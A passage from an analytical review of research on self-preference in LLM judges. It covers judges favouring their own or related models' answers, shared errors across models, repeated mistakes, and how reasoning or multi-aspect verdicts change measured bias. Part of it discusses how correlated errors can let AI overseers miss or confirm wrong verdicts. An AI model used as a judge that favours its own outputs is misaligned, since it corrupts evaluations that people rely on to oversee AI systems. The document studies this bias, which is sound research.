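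In the second row, the preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. How closely the models are related may explain little of the drop in the last row. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker judges, and judges that can't reliably tell two answers apart will show little preference for either.

Li and colleagues also asked the judges to identify their own students' text. In pairs, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier identified a student's teacher in 82.4% of cases, against 33% by chance, so the text carried clear traces of its origin. The judges' preference for their students' text is some of the best evidence that a judge can favour related text without recognising it.

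The leakage score has no outside standard of quality, but another experiment in the paper uses human verdicts. GPT-4 chose the answer humans had rejected 17.8 percentage points more often when a related student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, had written it than when the other model had. Wataoka and colleagues used the same measure. Errors in the human votes are less likely to explain this gap than the one for GPT-4's own answers. Models as weak as Vicuna and Alpaca probably lost most of their comparisons, and voting errors would then narrow the gap rather than widen it.

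Li and colleagues varied the size of only the students, the models that wrote the answers. They found that the smallest student in each of three series produced the most leakage, and they suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur in the training data, such as its format. The finding doesn't show whether larger judges favour their relatives more.

Other models are often trained on the output of strong models, which could hide the strong models' self-preference. If a judge compares its own answer with one from a model trained on its output, both will be familiar to it, so it will be less likely to choose its own. Proxy answers may be familiar for the same reason. Roytburg and colleagues removed proxies from the judge's own family, but another company may have trained its model on the judge's text without disclosing it.

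### Twelve judges of image captions

Models that read images show similar preferences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, which each captioned 4,500 photographs and then scored all 54,000 captions. After putting the judges' scores on a common scale, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions lay above the average score that all 12 judges gave those captions.

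All 12 models rated their own captions above that average, whether or not they could see human captions for comparison. Size and capability do not explain how the models ranked. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, had the highest score, at about 3.0. When the judges could see human captions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.64 and GPT-4o scored 0.55. The scores are hard to compare, though, because even a small difference can equal many standard deviations when the other judges nearly agree. Leaving out one judge, LLaVA-1.5, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

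Some judges favoured models known to be related to them. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses LLaVA-1.5's component for connecting the image reader to the language model and shares some of its training data. The four models built on Qwen language models mostly favoured one another, with nine of 12 scores above average. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, and their developers have disclosed no such link. Koyama and colleagues say they can't tell whether shared data or similar designs cause these preferences.

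### Changing the style and the training

Experiments that change the text or the judge can give stronger evidence of causation than correlations can. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous. They removed it from the reference panel because it had done the rewriting. The table gives DBG scores on AlpacaEval, in points.

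| Judge | Style after rewriting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The two Llama judges' scores fell by about 60%, and the Qwen judges' scores by 30% to 40%. Style therefore seems to affect large and small judges' scores by about the same proportion. The changes for the two largest judges are too small to support much of a conclusion. Removing DeepSeek-V3 from the panel had already raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.4 to 3.3, a larger change than the rewriting caused.

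The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar, but a strong model that rewrites a weak model's answer will probably improve it. Suppose the small judge's answers deserved to win 25% of the time before the rewriting and 40% afterwards. If the judge voted at random, its DBG score would fall from +25 to +10 even though it had no preference for any style.

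Li and colleagues ran a similar test with more specific changes, using Qwen3 8B to rewrite the students' answers without their style, format or characteristic wording. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For students of Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or the format, but only to 18.2% without the wording. The small effect of wording in the second group is hard to explain by perplexity alone, because replacing words directly changes how predictable a text is. Judges may respond more to an answer's style and format than to its exact words.

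Chen, Wang and colleagues also changed the judges by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. (The paper's text calls the models before this training instruct versions, but they are presumably the base versions.) The developers' own instruct versions, which were trained differently, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

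Shared training may have made the two models' answers equally familiar to both judges. It probably also brought the answers closer in quality and made the judges better at following the prompt, and either change could lower the score. A control would be to train each model on a different set of conversations, with both sets matched in size and quality. Because both judges were about the same size, the experiment also can't show whether training data explains any difference between small and large judges.

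### Where the judge's attention goes

Chen, Wang and colleagues looked inside the judge for a mechanism that could explain self-preference. They measured attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and averaged it over each answer for two judges, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each judge gave more attention to its own answers than the other judge gave to those same answers, and the researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference.

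The pattern does not show that attention causes the preference. A judge may attend to a passage because it is familiar, because it is good or because it contains a mistake. The pattern appeared in both judges, although by the DBG score only the base version clearly favoured its own answers over the other judge's. A causal test would change the attention weights and check whether the verdict changed. To help explain the trend, it would also need to include judges of several sizes.

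### Strong models make similar mistakes

Two answers can also resemble each other in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 from HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford. When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

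More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. According to the fitted equations, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 13 to 14 points more often on HELM. Coming from the same company adds about 7 points on the Hugging Face questions and about 2 on HELM.

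Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would choose the same option. Two models that are right 60% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 41% of them by chance. If they agree on 60%, their similarity is about 0.32. Across 130 models, similarity to equally accurate models from other developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this rise, which was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

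Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour similar models. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). The table gives the correlation between a judge's marks and the judge's similarity to the model being marked, after adjusting for that model's accuracy.

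| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.60 (7B) | 0.43 (32B), 0.42 (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 (8B) | 0.45 (3.1 70B), 0.35 (3.3 70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.65 (9B) | 0.65 (27B) |

The correlation between judges' marks and their similarity to the model being marked falls as judges get larger in two families and stays level in the third. In the same two families, the larger judges' marks also depend more on the accuracy of the model being marked. Goel and colleagues warn that favouritism could still increase as models' errors converge. They also say their results don't establish causation, since that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

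### How shared errors distort the measurement

The proxy control can understate self-preference when the judge and the proxies make the same errors. Suppose a judge favours its own wrong answer 60% of the time, a proxy with the same mistake 58% of the time and a proxy with a different mistake 35% of the time. If half the proxies share the judge's mistake, the excess over the proxy average is 13.5 points. If 80% share it, the excess is 6.6 points, although the judge treats each answer the same way. If errors become more alike as models improve, that alone should shrink the excess. Roytburg and colleagues found that the excess grew on MMLU, so converging errors can't explain the growth and may have concealed part of it.

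A panel of models can hide a judge's errors in the same way. If the panel makes the same mistake as the judge, it will confirm the wrong verdict, and the judge will appear fair.

Shared errors can also make a fair judge look biased. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers using a judge model's own answers as the key. The judge scored weaker models too high, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It scored stronger models too low because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

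A panel of weaker models can make a strong, fair judge look biased. Suppose the judge's answer is right and the rival's is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and most of the panel shares the rival's mistake on eight of them. The judge correctly counts 20 wins for itself, but the panel counts only 12. If they agree on everything else, the judge's DBG score is +8 points without any bias. This can happen more often the better a judge is compared with its panel, so a study that uses the same panel for increasingly capable judges could find growing self-preference even if every judge is fair.

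## Do strong judges repeat their own mistakes, and does reasoning before the verdict help?

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when answering the question and when grading the answers. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize its own writing or prefer familiar text. In that case, it would accept the same mistake from any other model.

### A mistake made twice

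Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of a round trip in which a driver covers 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. A model that averages the two speeds answers 45 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, because the trip covers 120 kilometres and takes three hours.

The model now has to judge its own answer of 45 against a rival's 40. It could solve the problem again and pick the answer that matches, but if it averages the speeds again, it will get 45 and choose its own answer. It could also check the rival's steps (two hours out, one hour back, 120 divided by 3), find no errors and choose the rival's answer.

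A simple model shows what this explanation predicts. Let *r* be the probability that the judge repeats its mistake, and assume that it then always chooses the answer that matches its new solution. If it doesn't repeat the mistake, assume that it still chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Then

harmful rate = *r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.6, the judge chooses its own wrong answer 64% of the time, and it chooses a proxy's answer just as often if the proxy also says 45. If the proxy says 50, neither answer matches the judge's new solution when the judge repeats its mistake. If the judge picks at random in those cases, it chooses the proxy's answer 34% of the time overall (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1). The excess is therefore 30 points when the proxy's wrong answer differs from the judge's and zero when it is the same.

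Repeated mistakes could become a larger share of a model's errors as it improves. Suppose a model repeats 20% of its careless slips and 90% of its misunderstandings. A weak model with 40 slips and 20 misunderstandings in 100 questions would repeat 43% of its errors. A strong model with 4 slips and 10 misunderstandings would repeat 70%. The harmful rate would rise even though the number of repeated errors falls from 26 to about 10.

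These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models more often give the same wrong answers as each other, which suggests that strong models' remaining errors depend more on the question and less on chance.

### Proxies with the same wrong answer

The most direct test of this explanation is the check in which Roytburg and colleagues kept only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If repeating the final answer accounted for all the self-preference, the excess would have vanished, but it remained in three strong judges. The standard errors imply 95% intervals for the excess of roughly 9 to 18 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 7 to 16 for Qwen2.5 32B and 3 to 13 for Qwen2.5 72B.

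The restriction should also have lowered the excess, since it removes the proxies whose answers don't match the judge's mistake. Across all eleven judges, the average excess was close to zero with or without the restriction. Among the three strong judges, the excess fell for Qwen2.5 72B, barely changed for the 32B model, and rose for Llama 3.3 70B.

These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, but they don't rule out a broader one, in which the judge repeats its whole line of reasoning. Two models can pick the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question for different reasons, and such a judge would then find its own explanation more convincing than the proxy's. The matching is even less clear for code, because the paper describes the test as keeping the letter choice constant while swapping the reasoning, which fits MMLU but not a program.

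Restricting the proxies may also have changed little, because many of them probably shared the judge's answer already. The restriction changes the set of questions too, since it keeps only those on which another model made the same error.

A preference for familiar wording could also produce the excess self-preference that remains. But in Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test, self-preference rose when both answers were in the judge's own style, which favours the explanation that judges repeat their own mistakes.

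Repeated mistakes could account for much of the harmful rate even if they add nothing to the excess. A judge that accepts the same error from every model has an excess of zero and can still reject most of the correct answers to questions it got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues publish only the excess for this test, so their results don't show how often the judges chose the matching proxies.

### Confident errors and hesitant ones

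Roytburg and colleagues attribute most harmful votes to uncertainty, partly because a judge's entropy when grading its own wrong answers correlates strongly with its entropy when grading a proxy's.

The repeated-mistake explanation instead predicts that a judge will be more certain when one answer matches its new solution than when neither does, so its entropy should be lower for its own wrong answer than for a proxy's different one. A correlation can't test this, because it would be just as high if every judge's entropy were 0.2 bits lower for its own answers.

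Some of the votes were also too confident to be guesses. When Qwen2.5 72B compared its own wrong answers on MMLU with right ones from Llama 3.2 1B, it preferred its own with an average probability of 99.6%. The average entropy of those votes was therefore at most 0.04 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The judge had either repeated its mistake or found its own argument much better than the very small model's.

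A further analysis reports a gap in entropy. From the paper's description, this seems to be the judge's entropy on questions it got wrong minus its entropy on questions it got right, though the paper gives no formula. The gap was positive in 41 of 56 experiments, with an average of 0.106 bits, about the same as lowering a judge's confidence from 90% to 86%. On average, then, judges hesitated slightly more when their own answer was wrong, which a judge that simply repeated all its mistakes would not do. The published table groups the gaps by benchmark, not by judge, so it doesn't show whether strong judges hesitate less than weak ones.

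### Harmful votes after short and long reasoning

Reasoning before the verdict should help if judges repeat mistakes because they answer too quickly, but it may just lead to the same answer if the mistake comes from a false belief.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested five of their eleven judges in three conditions. In the direct condition, the judge replied with a single letter. In the short-reasoning condition, the same judge wrote out its reasoning first. In the long-reasoning condition, the researchers switched to Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The table gives the harmful rates that the researchers report, in percent.

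| Judge | MATH500: direct | MATH500: short | MATH500: long | MMLU: direct | MMLU: short | MMLU: long | MBPP+: direct | MBPP+: short | MBPP+: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 | 48.1 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 | 21.1 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 63.6 | 40.4 | 33.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
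| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 68.4 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 41.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 76.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |

The rate falls at both steps for every judge on every benchmark. Short reasoning lowers the average by about 40% in mathematics and code but by only 18% on MMLU. The judges wrote about 160 tokens in mathematics and 170 on MMLU, so length doesn't explain the difference between those two. A more likely reason is that a judge can find an error in a calculation by working through it but can't work out a fact it has learned wrongly.

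Reasoning did not remove the differences between small and large judges. In mathematics, short reasoning cut Qwen2.5 7B's harmful rate by two-thirds but Qwen2.5 32B's by only a fifth. On MMLU, it also cut the smaller judge's rate by a larger proportion in both families. This pattern would be expected if larger models repeat their remaining errors more consistently. But the mathematics result comes from very few cases. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 32B model's rate rose from 80% to 100%, which could mean a change from four votes to five. Against GPT-4o, the two Qwen judges had almost equal rates after short reasoning, at 10.3% and 11.1%.

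The long-reasoning results are harder to interpret because the judge changed along with the amount of reasoning. The DeepSeek models graded their own answers, so they also faced a different set of errors. On code, the 32B DeepSeek model chose its own failed program over GPT-4o's correct one in 1.6% of cases, which requires at least 61 cases. The Qwen model's rates against GPT-4o (28% and 8%) could come from as few as 25 cases. The DeepSeek model therefore seems to have failed many more of the exercises that GPT-4o solved, and some of those failures may have been easy for any judge to spot. Direct verdicts from the same DeepSeek models would have shown how much of the fall came from reasoning.

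A lower harmful rate also doesn't guarantee better judgement, because the judges could call a tie. A judge that calls more ties after reasoning will choose its own wrong answers less often without choosing correct answers more often. It will also choose its own correct answers less often. Chen and colleagues don't report how reasoning affected verdicts on pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct.

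### Reasoning under the proxy control

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with the same five judges and found no consistent benefit. The table compares the average harmful rates in the two studies, in percent, with each judge weighted equally.

| Benchmark | Chen, Wei and colleagues: direct | Chen, Wei and colleagues: short reasoning | Roytburg and colleagues: direct | Roytburg and colleagues: short reasoning |
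|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 29.3 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 54.1 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| MBPP+ | 52.2 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 28.7 |

On code, the studies' results are nearly the same for judges that reason before the verdict but differ by 21 points for judges that don't. The way they count votes could explain this gap, because only Chen and colleagues count a slight leaning as a full vote. Once a judge has written an argument for one answer, it will usually give that answer's letter a probability close to 1, so the two methods produce almost the same figure. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on code may therefore come from how Chen and colleagues count votes when judges don't reason.

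Counting can't explain everything. After short reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B's harmful rate in mathematics was 19.3% in one study and 46.6% in the other.

The pattern differs again for the excess, which is measured in percentage points and subtracts the rate at which a judge chooses other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | MATH500: direct | MATH500: reasoning | MMLU: direct | MMLU: reasoning | MBPP+: direct | MBPP+: reasoning |
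|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The excess is lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. Among the Qwen judges, it is higher in only three of nine comparisons, two of them in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues nevertheless write that self-preference rose on MMLU and that reasoning seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Their description better fits the uncontrolled harmful rate, which rose on MMLU for four of the five judges.

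Those two increases look like repeated mistakes. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B chose other models' wrong solutions about 28% of the time, down from about 40%. But on their own wrong solutions, the 7B model's harmful rate barely changed (49.7% to 46.6%), and the 14B model's rose from 35.7% to 45.9%. A judge that solves the problem again and makes the same error would show this pattern, because its new solution would match its old answer but not most other wrong answers.

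On MMLU, reasoning made all five judges choose other models' wrong answers more often, with the average rising from about 44% to 58%. Repeated mistakes could also explain this. A question with four options has only three wrong ones, so when a judge reaches the same wrong option again, a proxy will often have chosen it too. The judge's harmful rate would then stay high while its excess shrank.

This reading needs caution because the two experiments don't cover the same set of cases. The experiment with reasoning includes more wrong answers for every judge, often several times as many, so the added cases could explain part of any change.

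Reasoning also didn't stop the excess from growing with model size. With reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher excess than Llama 3.1 8B on all three benchmarks. Qwen2.5 32B had a higher excess than Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU and code but a lower one in mathematics. The experiment didn't include Qwen2.5 72B, which had the highest excess in mathematics and code when judges replied directly.

### Reasoning models and everyday instructions

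Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5 32B, each against Llama 3.1 70B, on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. Two of the three, the 32B DeepSeek model from the tests above and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

| Judge | Own win rate (%) | Panel's win rate (%) | DBG score (points) |
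|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8 | 60.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0 | 92.4 | 0.6 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased. That seems to conflict with the tests with answer keys, where the same DeepSeek model had a much lower harmful rate than Qwen2.5 32B.

Most of the conflict disappears once the score allows for how often each model deserved to lose. The panel rejected 51% of the DeepSeek model's answers but only 39.8% of Qwen's, which gave the DeepSeek model more chances to claim undeserved wins. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B chose its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time. Its DBG score then implies that it rejected about 10.4% of its own better answers. A judge with exactly these two error rates and the DeepSeek model's answers would score

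0.51 × 22.3 − 0.49 × 10.4 = 6.3 points.

The DeepSeek model scored 4.8, so its higher score is not evidence that it favours itself more than Qwen does. The calculation is approximate because it mixes average probabilities with whole votes. The gap between 2.6 and 4.8 is also small for a sample of 500 items. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the items, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

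The paper also leaves unclear whether these judges reasoned before they voted. It says that the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answer for judgment, which could refer to the answers being compared, the verdicts or both. If the judges voted without reasoning first, the experiment tests the effects of training a model to reason, not those of reasoning before a verdict.

Yang and colleagues, using pairs of roughly equal quality, measured a bias of 12.4 points for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B and 9.0 for the ordinary version. The thinking version chose its own answers slightly less often than the ordinary version did (47.6% against 50.4%). Its bias is higher only because the drop was larger for the preselected answers by other models (35.2% against 41.5%). Each bias has a typical standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference of 3.4 points could easily be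 chance.

DeepSeek-R1 had a bias of −9.7 points, compared with 2.4 for DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length by default. But R1 chose even the preselected answers in both orders only 10.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices, so its bias figure may not measure preference. In both comparisons, the reasoning model and its counterpart also wrote different answers, as the DeepSeek models did in the tests with answer keys.

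### A separate verdict on each aspect of quality

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by breaking the verdict into parts. The judge compares the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and must choose A or B each time. The answer that wins at least three comparisons wins overall. The researchers applied the method to judges whose bias exceeded 8 points in either direction. They report that it reduced bias by 31.5% on average and that the judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones.

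For each judge, the improvement is

(bias before − bias after) / bias before.

A judge with a bias of 30 points and an average improvement would still have a bias of about 20.5.

Asking a judge to compare answers on five separate aspects is meant to reduce self-preference, because a familiar style may sway an overall impression more than a judgement on a narrow question, such as which answer is more accurate. This works only if the judge favours its own answer less on the separate questions than it does overall, since counting five votes does not reduce bias by itself. A judge that favoured its own answer 60% of the time on each aspect would give it the majority 68% of the time if the five choices were independent, and 60% of the time if one overall impression decided them all.

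The bias figure can also fall if the longer prompt makes a judge less consistent. The figure is the difference between two rates, and both count only choices that the judge makes in both answer orders. If the prompt lowered both rates by 31.5%, the bias would fall by 31.5% too, although the judge would still favour its own answers by the same ratio.

The comparison may also involve more than one change. The paper's mitigation section describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the same five aspects, but its main bias measurements come from direct comparisons that the judge answers with one letter. If the baseline did score answers separately, some of the improvement could come from placing the answers side by side.

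Dividing the verdict into five votes is more likely to help with style than with repeated mistakes. A judge that averages the driver's two speeds again will still vote for 45 on accuracy and probably on logic. If it does both, its own answer needs only one more vote to win.
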